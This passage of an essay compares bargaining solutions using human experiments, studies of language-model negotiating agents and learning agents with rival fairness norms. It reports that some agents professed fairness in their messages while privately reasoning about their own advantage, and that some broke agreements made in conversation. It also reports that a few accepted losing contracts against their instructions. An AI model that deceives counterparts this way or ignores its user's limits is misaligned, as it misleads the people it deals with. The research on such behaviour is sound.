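The shares overlap because some rules predict the same agreement in some versions. Equal division matches the most agreements exactly but ranks fifth by distance, since it is far off whenever people respond to very unequal fallbacks. It can therefore look like a success or a failure if only one measure is reported. Deal-me-out does well on both. Navarro and Veszteg obtained a similar ranking with another 84 people, who divided tokens instead of hens.

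Deal-me-out uses the fallback only as a minimum, which may be why it succeeds. Under the Nash rule, each extra hen in a person's fallback should raise their share of an untaxed division by half a hen. The actual increase was about 0.1 hens in most versions and about 0.3 where equal incomes would have left someone below their fallback. People do reward a strong fallback, but much less than the standard rules would.

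Across the experiments, people tend to agree on equal money when both parties can see the money and equality costs little. If they can see only tickets or chips, equal numbers of these predict agreements better. As equality costs more, some pairs move to deals with a larger total and others give more weight to fallbacks. When equal incomes cost 62 per cent of the fallback, the egalitarian solution came closest to the agreements, with deal-me-out just behind. The Nash rule correctly predicts the direction of some of these changes, but neither it nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule clearly beats the rest in any condition.

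The participants were mostly students who bargained with strangers for small sums. Larger stakes could make people less willing to give up money for equality. Experience may also affect which norm people follow, a question that Binmore and co-authors studied in a 1993 experiment.

### Judgements about needs and tastes

People may also accept an agreement that they would not call just. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, therefore studied ethical judgements about dividing goods between others. They used the answers to evaluate utilitarianism, a maximin rule and several rules from bargaining theory, and examined whether differences in needs, tastes or beliefs could justify an unequal division. Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, describes one such survey case, about dividing 12 grapefruit.

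Suppose two people who need a vitamin are dividing 12 grapefruit, and the first absorbs twice as much of the vitamin from each grapefruit as the second. The egalitarian rule gives 4 grapefruit to the first person and 8 to the second, so that they absorb the same amount. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give each of them 6, and the utilitarian rule gives all 12 to the first person. Now suppose both people are healthy, but the first enjoys each grapefruit twice as much as the second. The payoff numbers are the same, so each rule recommends the same division as it did before.

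For the same payoffs, people are more willing to equalise benefits when recipients differ in their needs than when they differ in their tastes. A rule that uses only the payoff numbers cannot fit both sets of judgements. This counts against welfarism, the assumption that only payoffs matter, more than against any one of the four rules.

Multiplying both people's payoffs by the same number does not change the division under any of the four rules. A defender of welfarism therefore cannot reply only that a unit of health should count for more than a unit of enjoyment. The payoff from meeting a need must also change differently with quantity, for example because more of the vitamin is worth little once a person has enough.

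## Which solution AI agents' agreements approximate

Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). In such an agent, a large language model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, reads the other side's offers and writes the replies. Researchers can run thousands of negotiations between agents more easily than they can recruit a hundred people, so one might expect clearer evidence on agents than on people.

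It is unclear which solution AI agents' agreements approximate, because several of the main experiments use payoffs for which the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all recommend an equal split. The agents often miss that split by an amount that depends on which models are bargaining, which roles they play and what their users have told them, and none of the four rules takes these factors into account.

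### Bargaining over a payment

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60 dollars a unit. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree.

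The quantity determines the total profit, and the payment only divides it between the two sides, so the frontier is a straight line. If we ignore the cost of delay, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all recommend an equal split of the largest possible profit, so an unequal split is evidence against all three.

The agents came close to efficiency. They agreed in 98.9 per cent of the negotiations and obtained 95.4 per cent of the available profit, before any deduction for delay. Buyers received 53.5 per cent of the profit on average, close to an equal split, but their share varied widely between models. The table gives the buyer's share when the same model played both sides.

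| Company | Flagship model | Mid-tier model | Baseline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

The buyer's share ranges from 38 to 91 per cent across the nine models. The buyer's private knowledge of demand might justify a somewhat larger share, but it cannot explain this range, since buyers had the same advantage with every model. The feasible set and the disagreement point also stayed the same, so no single rule can describe all nine models' agreements.

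Nor can differences in bargaining skill explain the table, because a model that bargains with a copy of itself faces an equally skilled opponent.

The shares also changed when models from different companies bargained with each other. Google's flagship, Gemini-3-Pro, got 67 per cent of the profit as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller against the other two flagships. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent as a seller, so the 91 per cent it got as a buyer against itself seems to have resulted in good part from facing a weak seller. For any two companies, swapping which model bought and which sold changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

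Some agents accepted contracts that lost them money. The baseline models did so in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the mid-tier models in 0.6 per cent and the flagship models in none. The people in the hen experiment who accepted less than their fallbacks often wanted equal incomes, but the agents mostly made arithmetic mistakes. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods, although it had been instructed to reject any such offer.

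### The effect of instructions

Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor in its prompt and told both agents both factors. In the alternating-offers game, a party with a higher discount factor is more patient and gets a larger share. When the buyer's factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, theory predicted that the buyer would get 91 per cent of the profit, but it got 71 per cent. When the factors were swapped, the buyer's predicted share was 13 per cent, but it got 40 per cent.

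On a straight frontier, the weighted Nash rule divides the profit in proportion to the bargaining weights. The predicted split for a patient buyer implies weights of about 10 to 1, while the agents' agreements imply about 2.4 to 1. For a patient seller, the figures are 6.7 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. In both cases, the agents settled between the predicted split and an equal one. People in the hen experiment similarly gave fallbacks only part of the weight that Nash's rule requires.

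Liang and Xu attribute 90 per cent of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience. But the four factors in their calculation explained only about 15 per cent of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14 per cent of the total. The company that made the model was not one of the four factors.

An agent's patience is also a strange reason for an unequal division. A round of bargaining between agents takes seconds, and the user sets the discount factor. Even a user in a hurry can set a high one and may get better terms, though the best setting varied with the model and the role. It is hard to see why a user would deserve more for choosing a higher setting, whether or not real patience should be rewarded.

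Even the form of the conversation affected the split. When two copies of GPT-5-mini could exchange only numerical offers, not messages, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 per cent. An experimenter who saw only the second figure might conclude that GPT-5-mini splits profits equally.

### Stronger and weaker models

In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long classified marketplace for employees at its San Francisco office, with AI agents representing both the buyers and the sellers of real goods. One aim was to learn whether stronger models would have an advantage. According to Liang and Xu, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. The prices show who had the advantage, but to compare a sale with the four rules we would also need to know how much the item was worth to each side.

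*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found the same tendency in more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable models achieved a larger total and also took more from weaker opponents. The change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of current leading models. Gaps in capability had less effect on treaty bargaining than on the other two games. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its results.

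Strength only partly explains how models divide the profit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a larger share than the company's weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles, taking 65 per cent as the seller and 52 per cent as the buyer. But Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller among the three flagships, even though it captured nearly all of the available profit when it bargained with itself. Liang and Xu conclude that capability reliably increases the total profit, but that a strong model can still get a poor share of it against another company's model.

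### Contracts with several terms

In the supply negotiations, the agents knew most of the figures they needed. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder problem, in which each knows only its own valuations. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, contains 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. Buyers and sellers negotiate a price together with other terms, such as delivery time or lease length. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3-38B.

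The other terms can increase the total gain. Suppose fast delivery is worth 10 dollars to the buyer and costs the seller 4. Including it adds 6 dollars to the total, whoever ends up with them. The price, on the other hand, only transfers money. If we divide both parties' gains by the largest possible total, the frontier for one buyer and one seller is

r_b + r_s = 1,

where r_b is the buyer's gain and r_s the seller's. Without a deal, both get 0. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions therefore coincide again, at (0.5, 0.5), and the utilitarian rule accepts every point on the line. Liu and colleagues also rescored the contracts with diminishing returns on the other terms. That leaves the frontier straight, because an extra dollar still counts the same for both sides.

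The agents usually reached an agreement, but the agreements were rarely good. The average total gain from these agreements was between 57 and 67 per cent of the maximum, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier most often, in 21.2 per cent of its agreements. At most 8.9 per cent of any model's agreements were both close to the frontier and balanced.

The test for balance was also lenient. It required the product of the two gains to be at least 0.20, out of a maximum of 0.25, so a 72 to 28 split on the frontier passes. Most of Claude's agreements near the frontier still failed it.

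Liu and colleagues report the average total gain and the average gain of whichever side got less, so we can estimate how unequal the agreements were. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the average gain of the side that got more. The figures are percentages of the largest possible total gain, and failed negotiations count as 0.

| Model | Total gain | Side that got less | Side that got more |
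|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 54 | 14.8 | 39.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 11.9 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35 | 8.3 | 26.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 29 | 8.5 | 20.5 |

One side got between 2.4 and 3.2 times as much as the other, far from the equal split that three of the rules recommend. However, the agents could not have aimed precisely at an equal split, because neither knew what the contract was worth to the other. Their prompts also contained no instruction to split equally, and described the buyer as looking for a good deal and the seller as trying to maximise profit "while being reasonable". Many of the tasks also involved several buyers or sellers, and an agent that can turn to someone else has a better fallback than 0.

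Private valuations may also explain some of the inefficiency. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares 216 people with language-model agents and statistical agents in a game of trading coloured chips. It cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that when the parties have private information, no procedure can in general guarantee efficient agreements and also make it in everyone's interest to be honest. An inefficient outcome in such a setting therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent has rejected the efficiency axiom.

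The results also suggest that a company's models do not consistently favour buyers or sellers. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Alibaba's Qwen models favoured the buyer. In AgenticPay, a different Qwen model scored 30.8 as a seller and 23.1 as a buyer, on a scale that rewards an agent for its own gain and for agreeing quickly. The unequal divisions thus seem to depend on the combination of model and task, so it is risky to generalise from either experiment.

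### Sharing resources

Agents that split visible resources equally may still gain unequally. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had its own projects, which needed different mixtures of resources and earned different rewards. The agents exchanged up to five messages each, then chose their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests for a resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing, as in Nash's demand game. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds.

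The four rules cannot be told apart here either. By design, both agents have the same best possible reward, and the plan with the largest total can favour either of them. Suppose the plans with the largest total give the agents (70, 30) and (30, 70). If the agents take turns or toss a coin, each can expect 50. All four rules accept this outcome because it splits the largest total equally.

The agents seldom took turns. When they faced the same projects repeatedly, the agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next only 16.3 per cent of the time, and it changed after every round in only 2.2 per cent of cases. These figures include games in which both agents could have their best reward at once and had no need to take turns. Still, agents seem no more inclined to take turns than people are to toss a coin.

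In 12.5 per cent of rounds, both agents asked for the same quantity of a resource. Of these rounds, 48.8 per cent fell short of the largest joint reward. Yao and colleagues call this "perfunctory fairness" and regard it as a shortcut that spares the agents from finding out what each needs. Roth and Malouf's bargainers similarly split their chips equally.

Equal splits probably did little harm, though. Averaged over all pairings and conditions, the agents missed the largest joint reward in about 48 per cent of rounds, including those in which they asked for too much. If the figure for equal splits also includes such rounds, equal splits did no worse than other divisions. An additional experiment with Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini also suggests this. When both agents could see each other's projects from the start, inferior equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds, but the agents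 still achieved the largest joint reward only about half the time.

A more serious problem was that the agents kept to their early plans. The share of inferior allocations that they repeated unchanged rose from 23.1 to 46.7 per cent when they had full information. Each model could find the best allocation when it worked alone with all the facts, so reasoning ability was not the obstacle. An agreement between two agents may therefore reflect who made the first proposal more than any standard of fairness.

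### Dividing items that the parties value differently

A lopsided frontier arises when two parties divide objects that they value differently. Suppose A and B divide a bicycle, a desk and a lamp, which are worth 40, 40 and 10 to A and 12, 32 and 16 to B. If B gets everything, the payoffs are (0, 60). Giving A the bicycle makes them (40, 48), adding the desk makes them (80, 16), and adding the lamp makes them (90, 0). These are the four deals of the running example. The remaining divisions lie inside the polygon, so the feasible set with lotteries is the same as before.

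*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025) studied this kind of game with nine language model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents that followed simple fixed strategies. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treated the choice of agent as a game too, and looked for equilibria in which no user would gain by switching agents. They judged the agents by total welfare, by how much a user could gain from switching, and by whether the divisions were free of envy.

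A division is free of envy if each party values its own share at least as highly as the other party's share. The table shows whether each of the four solutions passes this test, using expected values where the solution is a lottery.

| Rule | Payoffs | B's share as A values it | A's share as B values it | Who is envious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (50, 40) | 40 | 20 | Nobody |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (54.5, 36.4) | 35.5 | 23.6 | Nobody |
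| Egalitarian | (44.4, 44.4) | 45.6 | 15.6 | A, slightly |
| Utilitarian | (80, 16) | 10 | 44 | B |

Envy can therefore help detect utilitarian and egalitarian agreements, but it can't help distinguish the Nash solution from the Kalai–Smorodinsky one. With two parties who can use lotteries, both rules give each party at least half of its best possible gain, so neither ever causes envy. An envy-free agreement also may not be near any of the four solutions. If A gets the bicycle and the lamp and B gets the desk, the payoffs are (50, 32) and nobody is envious, but a lottery could give B 8 more units without reducing A's payoff.

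The OpenAI models o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of welfare and fairness, and they were the hardest to exploit. A strategy that refused to give way revealed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. This makes it harder to attribute a standard of fairness to an agent, because its typical agreement may depend on its partner. A model that divides items fairly with a cooperative partner may get a poor share from a stubborn one. These models are now old, so the ranking is less interesting than the method.

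### What models judge to be fair

An agent that negotiates for a user pursues that user's interests, whereas a model asked to recommend a compromise between other people acts more like an arbitrator. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, gave the second task to people and to several language models. Each scenario described three health policies and how much each would benefit three groups of equal size, for example by reducing the cost of a medical visit. The participants chose the best compromise.

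Suppose one policy saves three groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and another saves each of them 51 dollars. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). In scenarios where sum and product disagreed, people who saw only the numbers chose the policy with the largest product in 116 of 216 responses and the one with the largest sum in 37. People who also saw charts chose the policy with the largest product in between 145 and 165 of 216 responses.

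This is weaker evidence for Nash's rule than it appears. The benefits in these scenarios could only be 1, 51 or 101, so the largest product and the largest sum can belong to different policies only when one policy gives all three groups 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. The policy with the largest product is then always the perfectly equal one, which is also the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky choice. People may have picked it because it was equal. In scenarios where the same policy had the largest sum and the largest product, only 56 of 132 responses without charts picked that policy, not far above the 44 expected from random choice.

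Moore and colleagues have better evidence from scenarios with benefits drawn at random between 1 and 101, where people again preferred the product to the sum. People also preferred the product to a rule that maximises the smallest benefit, and this result does distinguish Nash's rule from an egalitarian one. Across three existing collections of moral and social judgements, choosing the product over the sum changed the answer in between 0.7 and 15 per cent of cases.

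The best language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But in the scenarios limited to 1, 51 and 101, it did little better than chance when the same policy had both the highest sum and the highest product, unless its prompt explained how to calculate the product. It may have recognised the equal policy when there was one but otherwise compared the policies poorly. Smaller models were closer to random choice. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

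A model may not bargain for the agreement it would judge fair as an outsider. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models in AgenticPay reached very unequal agreements, but they might still recommend equal ones to other people. That would be no more inconsistent than a lawyer believing an even settlement is fair and still asking for more on behalf of a client.

What agents say about fairness during a negotiation is also an unreliable guide. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare agents' public messages with their private reasoning, and found that some agents appealed to fairness while reasoning privately about their own advantage. Google's models did this more often as sellers, and Alibaba's more often as buyers. In the resource game, Yao and colleagues found that agents appealed to fairness in 17.4 per cent of rounds and abandoned an agreement made in the conversation in 17.1 per cent, although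 the latter may have been forgetfulness as often as bad faith.

### A test that would separate the four rules

An experimenter could test all four rules with the bicycle, the desk and the lamp. The agents would negotiate for users who receive a dollar for each unit of value, or nothing if the agents fail to agree. The experimenter would not need lotteries if they ran the test twice, once with the original values and once with all of B's values doubled. Without lotteries, the egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller of the two users' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule maximizes the smaller gain when each is measured as a fraction of that user's best possible gain.

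| Rule | A's items with the original values | A's items with B's values doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Bicycle | Bicycle |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Bicycle and lamp | Bicycle and lamp |
| Egalitarian | Bicycle | Bicycle and lamp |
| Utilitarian | Bicycle and desk | Bicycle |

B gets whatever A does not. Each rule predicts a different pair of results, so if a model consistently followed one of them, its results would show which one. The same two agents should negotiate both versions, with no memory of the first when they negotiate the second, because they might otherwise repeat their earlier division.

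The experimenter would have to let every model play both A and B, against itself and against models from other companies. Otherwise a model's strength in one role could be mistaken for a standard of fairness. With lotteries, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ by only 5 per cent of A's best payoff, which is less than the smallest shift that Liang and Xu observed when two companies' models swapped roles. A thousand negotiations by one model would measure that model's behaviour precisely but provide little evidence about other models, so they should not be treated as a thousand independent subjects.

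Two further variations would help interpret the results. In one, each agent would be told only its own values, which would show whether agents that cannot compare gains switch from equalizing them to dividing the items equally by number. In the other, the same models would recommend a division between two strangers whose values match the agents'. Comparing the division a model recommends with the one it negotiates would measure how far its conduct as a party departs from the standard of fairness it applies as an arbitrator.

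## Why rival standards of fairness can make AI agents fail to agree

Suppose one company's agent always seeks the utilitarian agreement and another company's agent always seeks the egalitarian one. Each would reach an efficient agreement with a copy of itself. But if the utilitarian agent bargains as A, it will ask for 80, and the egalitarian agent, as B, will ask for 44.4. No deal or lottery meets both demands, so the negotiation can end without an agreement even if neither agent is greedy and both could have gained from a deal.

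### Choosing among many equilibria

Every point on the frontier is an equilibrium of Nash's original demand game. Each agent's best demand is whatever the other leaves available, but neither can work out by reasoning alone how much that will be.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people solve such problems with focal points, agreements that stand out enough for each party to expect the other to choose them. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, give the example of driving. Before any law required it, drivers in England had settled on the left and drivers in France on the right. Either side works if everyone in the country chooses the same one.

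A rule of fairness can serve the same purpose. If A and B both know that they will both use Nash's rule, A expects B to demand 40 and can do no better than demand 50. This works even if A doesn't care about fairness, but only if the rule stands out from its rivals. An even split of a transferable payoff stands out because all four rules allow it. For A and B, however, each rule selects a different agreement, and there is a respectable argument for each.

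Focal points also work less well when the parties, unlike most pairs of drivers, want different outcomes. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* describes 2008 experiments by Crawford and co-authors in which both players had to pick the same option to earn anything. In the most extreme cases, a difference of only 2 per cent in what the players earned from an option made them match less often than if they had chosen at random. The difference for A is much larger, since the utilitarian agreement is worth 80 per cent more to A than the egalitarian one.

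### The sixteen pairings

Suppose that A and B each pick one of the four rules and demand what it gives them. The table shows the payoffs.

| A's rule and demand | B egalitarian (44.4) | B Nash (40) | B Kalai–Smorodinsky (36.4) | B utilitarian (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian (44.4) | (44.4, 44.4) | (44.4, 40) | (44.4, 36.4) | (44.4, 16) |
| Nash (50) | Impasse | (50, 40) | (50, 36.4) | (50, 16) |
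| Kalai–Smorodinsky (54.5) | Impasse | Impasse | (54.5, 36.4) | (54.5, 16) |
| Utilitarian (80) | Impasse | Impasse | Impasse | (80, 16) |

In four of the 16 pairings, the parties use the same rule and reach an efficient agreement. In six, each party's rule gives it more than the other's would, so their demands are incompatible. In the other six, each party's rule gives it less than the other's would, so both get what they ask for but some of the possible gain goes unused.

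If all 16 pairings were equally likely, A would average 32.3 and B 18.6, a total of 50.9. If both used the same rule, the total would be at least 88.9 under any of the four. A would do better under any shared rule than it does on average across the 16 pairings, and so would B under any except the utilitarian one. In practice, impasse may occur more often than in six of 16 cases, because a party that can choose its rule has a reason to choose one that favours it.

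The table treats every incompatible pair of demands alike. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B on Nash's, they lose everything, even though the two solutions differ by less than 5 units for A. Parties who can choose between rules would consider how much they would lose by giving way, so small differences should cause fewer failures than large ones.

Suppose A and B consider only the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, and neither knows which one the other will use. A can demand 80 under the utilitarian rule or 44.4 under the egalitarian rule, while B can demand 16 or 44.4. Each party's lower demand is safe because it is compatible with both of the other's possible demands. There are two equilibria in which both parties use the same rule, but they have no way to know which one to expect. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each party chooses at random, with probabilities that make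 the other indifferent between its two demands.

A is indifferent if

80 × (probability that B demands 16) = 44.4,

so B demands 16 with probability 0.56 and 44.4 with probability 0.44. B is indifferent if

44.4 × (probability that A demands 44.4) = 16,

so A demands 44.4 with probability 0.36 and 80 with probability 0.64. They reach an impasse when both make the larger demand, which happens with probability 0.64 × 0.44, or about 28 per cent.

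If the choice is between the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash rules, then by the same reasoning A demands 54.5 instead of 50 with probability 1 − 36.4/40, or 9 per cent, and B demands 40 instead of 36.4 with probability 1 − 50/54.5, or 8 per cent. The chance that they fail to agree is the product of these two probabilities, which is less than 1 per cent.

For any two rules that the parties rank in opposite ways, the chance is

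(1 − a/a′)(1 − b/b′),

where a′ and b′ are the payoffs that A and B each get under the rule they prefer, and a and b are their payoffs under the other rule. Each bracket is the fraction of its preferred payoff that a party loses by giving way.

| The two rules | A's loss from giving way | B's loss from giving way | Chance of impasse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 8% | 9% | 0.8% |
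| Egalitarian and Nash | 11% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky | 19% | 18% | 3.4% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky and utilitarian | 32% | 56% | 18% |
| Nash and utilitarian | 38% | 60% | 23% |
| Egalitarian and utilitarian | 44% | 64% | 28% |

Whether parties fail to agree therefore depends more on how far apart their standards' solutions are than on whether the standards differ. In this example, parties who weigh what they would lose by giving way would rarely fail to agree because one favored Nash and the other Kalai–Smorodinsky, though defenders of the two solutions have long disagreed. Nearly all the risk of failure comes from the utilitarian rule, whose solution lies far from the other three.

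Rival standards can cause losses besides impasse. In the mixed equilibrium between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, each party averages only what it could get by playing safe, which is 44.4 for A and 16 for B. Both play safe about a fifth of the time, which leaves gains unused.

All of this assumes that the parties respond to incentives, but an agent may have learned one rule in training and be unable to depart from it. In a 2021 working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues compare such an agent to a house buyer in an example from Schelling. The buyer's board has authorised him to pay 16,000 dollars and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets his price, unless the seller has made a similar commitment to 19,000 dollars. Training can commit an agent in the same way, and two companies that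 train their agents separately may not discover that the rules conflict until the agents meet.

### An experiment that gave people different standards

Binmore and colleagues tested whether a group of people would keep to a standard the experimenters had chosen for them. They divided 252 students at the University of Michigan into groups of 12. Each group played the same demand game 50 times, and the students changed partners and roles between games. They bargained for lottery tickets, each with a 1 per cent chance of winning 10 dollars. The feasible set was lopsided, with the egalitarian solution at (4.1, 4.1) and the utilitarian one at (9.9, 2.1).

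The first ten games were practice against computer opponents, whose demands gradually approached one of the four solutions. The other 40 games were against members of the group. After every second game, each student's screen showed what the other members had last demanded, and in most groups it also helped the student find the best response to those demands.

Following Nash, the experiment blurred the frontier of the feasible set, so that the computer accepted a pair of demands just outside the set with a probability that declined with distance. In theory, this leaves only equilibria close to the Nash solution. But the students could change their demands only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, which left 12 equilibria, from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5). This range included the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions but not the egalitarian and utilitarian ones.

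The table averages the median demands of the 16 groups that had the extra help.

| Solution used in practice | Its location | Demands at the start of real play | Demands at the end | Fair amount for the first role, in the students' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (4.1, 4.1) | (4.8, 3.8) | (6.7, 3.5) | 6.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.8, 3.4) | (6.5, 3.3) | (7.6, 3.2) | 7.5 |
| Nash | (8.4, 2.9) | (8.0, 3.0) | (8.3, 3.0) | 8.1 |
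| Utilitarian | (9.9, 2.1) | (9.0, 2.3) | (8.5, 2.8) | 8.3 |

After ten practice games, each group started near the solution it had practised, although the utilitarian one was the hardest to teach. The egalitarian and utilitarian groups then moved away from theirs. At (4.1, 4.1), one more ticket is a gain of 24 per cent for the first role, while the second role has to give up only about 6 per cent. It was therefore worth the risk for the first role to demand slightly more, and the second role did better by demanding less. By the end, the median student usually earned within a fraction of a cent of what the best response would have earned.

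Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that the on-screen help may have encouraged students to look for the best response. But five more groups, who practised the egalitarian solution and played without the indicator of expected winnings, moved even further from that solution, to (7.3, 3.3).

The practice games still affected later demands. The median demand in the first role ended between 6.4 and 7.2 tickets in every group that had practised the egalitarian solution with the full display, and between 7.9 and 9.3 in every group that had practised the utilitarian solution. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* cites the experiment as evidence that inducing an equilibrium can have lasting effects. This is consistent with groups moving away from the two extreme solutions, since several equilibria were available and each group tended to stop at one near where it had started.

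Binmore and colleagues never had members of different groups play each other, but the final demands suggest what would have happened at first. Someone from a typical utilitarian-trained group would demand 8.5 tickets in the first role, and someone from a typical egalitarian-trained group would demand 3.5 in the second. Those demands lie beyond even the blurred part of the frontier, so both players would get nothing, even though each had learned to bargain successfully within their own group. If they swapped roles, the egalitarian-trained player would demand 6.7 and the utilitarian-trained player 2.8, which are compatible but leave about half a ticket unused.

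They might also both believe they were being fair. After the last game, the students said what they thought each role should get, and their answers followed what had happened in their group. When a group's median final demand was one ticket higher, the median amount its members considered fair was almost exactly one ticket higher too. The relationship was much weaker for individuals, and only 35 per cent of the students said that people ought to "play fair" in such a situation instead of using their bargaining power. Even so, appealing to people's sense of fairness would probably not have resolved a clash between two groups, because each group's sense of fairness had adapted to its own convention.

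People in mixed pairs would probably have adjusted within a few dozen games, as the students did in their own groups. Separately trained agents may not get that chance, particularly if they meet only once or do not learn after release. They may also adjust more slowly. In simulations that Binmore and colleagues ran before the experiment, artificial players responding to each other's last demands moved along the frontier much more slowly than the students later did, probably because the artificial players' demands varied less.

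### Learning agents with rival norms

Stastny and colleagues tested the problem on small learning agents in the 2021 draft and in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Their simplest game, which the agents played repeatedly, is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, they get (4, 1). If both choose Stravinsky, they get (2, 2), and if they choose differently, both get nothing. The utilitarian rule selects Bach and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both a fair coin toss between the two, worth (3, 1.5) on average.

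One of the two training methods, a form of tit-for-tat, starts from a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for both players together. The agent learns the form of cooperation that maximises this score. It also learns how to punish, and does so when it detects that the other agent has stopped cooperating. Some agents maximised the total payoff, while others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality.

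The experimenters compared self-play, in which two agents that had trained together played each other, with cross-play, in which the agents came from separate training runs. The draft reports these average payoffs over 40 runs.

| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian | (3.97, 1.01) | (3.87, 0.97) |
| Both averse to inequality | (2.00, 2.00) | (2.00, 2.00) |
| One of each | Not applicable | (0.00, 0.00) |

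Separate training did little harm when the agents had the same welfare function, but agents with different ones went to different concerts every time and got nothing. The tit-for-tat agents did not punish this, because they did not treat it as a failure to cooperate, and they had no other way to respond. Unlike in the demand game, it made no difference which agent had which welfare function, because two agents who each generously choose the concert the other prefers still end up at different concerts.

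The other method, LOLA, gives the agents no explicit standard. As each agent learns, it takes into account how its own changes will affect what the other learns. In self-play, the agents averaged (2.69, 1.34), and almost every pair ended up always choosing Bach, always choosing Stravinsky or alternating between them. In cross-play, they averaged (1.30, 0.70), less than the (1.5, 0.75) that two agents would have averaged by each tossing a coin every round. Agents can thus acquire incompatible standards without any designer choosing them.

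With both methods, agents from separate runs still cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the only outcome that stands out as cooperative. This is good evidence that having several reasonable agreements to choose from, rather than separate training alone, caused the failures.

The more complicated test was a coin game in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid. They can pick up one kind of coin only by reaching it together. Doing this every time produces the largest total reward but benefits one agent more. Each agent can also pick up another kind of coin alone if the coin is its own colour. Under a norm that promotes equality, the less favoured agent can sometimes do this without being punished.

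Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of tit-for-tat agents from 0 to 1, where 0 meant a complete failure to cooperate and 1 meant the best possible result by either of the two standards. An agent marked "either" in the table could switch between the standards.

| First agent's standard | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent averse to inequality | Second agent either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
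| Averse to inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents held rival standards, the score depended heavily on which agent held which standard. One mismatch scored 0.12 and the reverse scored 0.92, probably for the same reason as in the table of 16 pairings. If the favoured agent is utilitarian and the other takes coins alone to reduce the inequality, the favoured agent may see this as cheating and punish it. If the favoured agent would tolerate such behaviour but the other never tries it, there is nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues found that the agents sometimes punished behaviour meant to serve an impartial standard. In such cases, a disagreement about fairness becomes a conflict that each side believes the other started.

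These results come from tiny agents in artificial games, and the experimenters told the agents each other's rewards. They also tuned the training so that the agents did well in self-play, and discarded some failed runs, including some in which utilitarian agents had learned the egalitarian outcome. We can therefore infer little about larger systems from the size of the losses, but the mechanism does not depend on the agents being small.

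### Flexibility and its price

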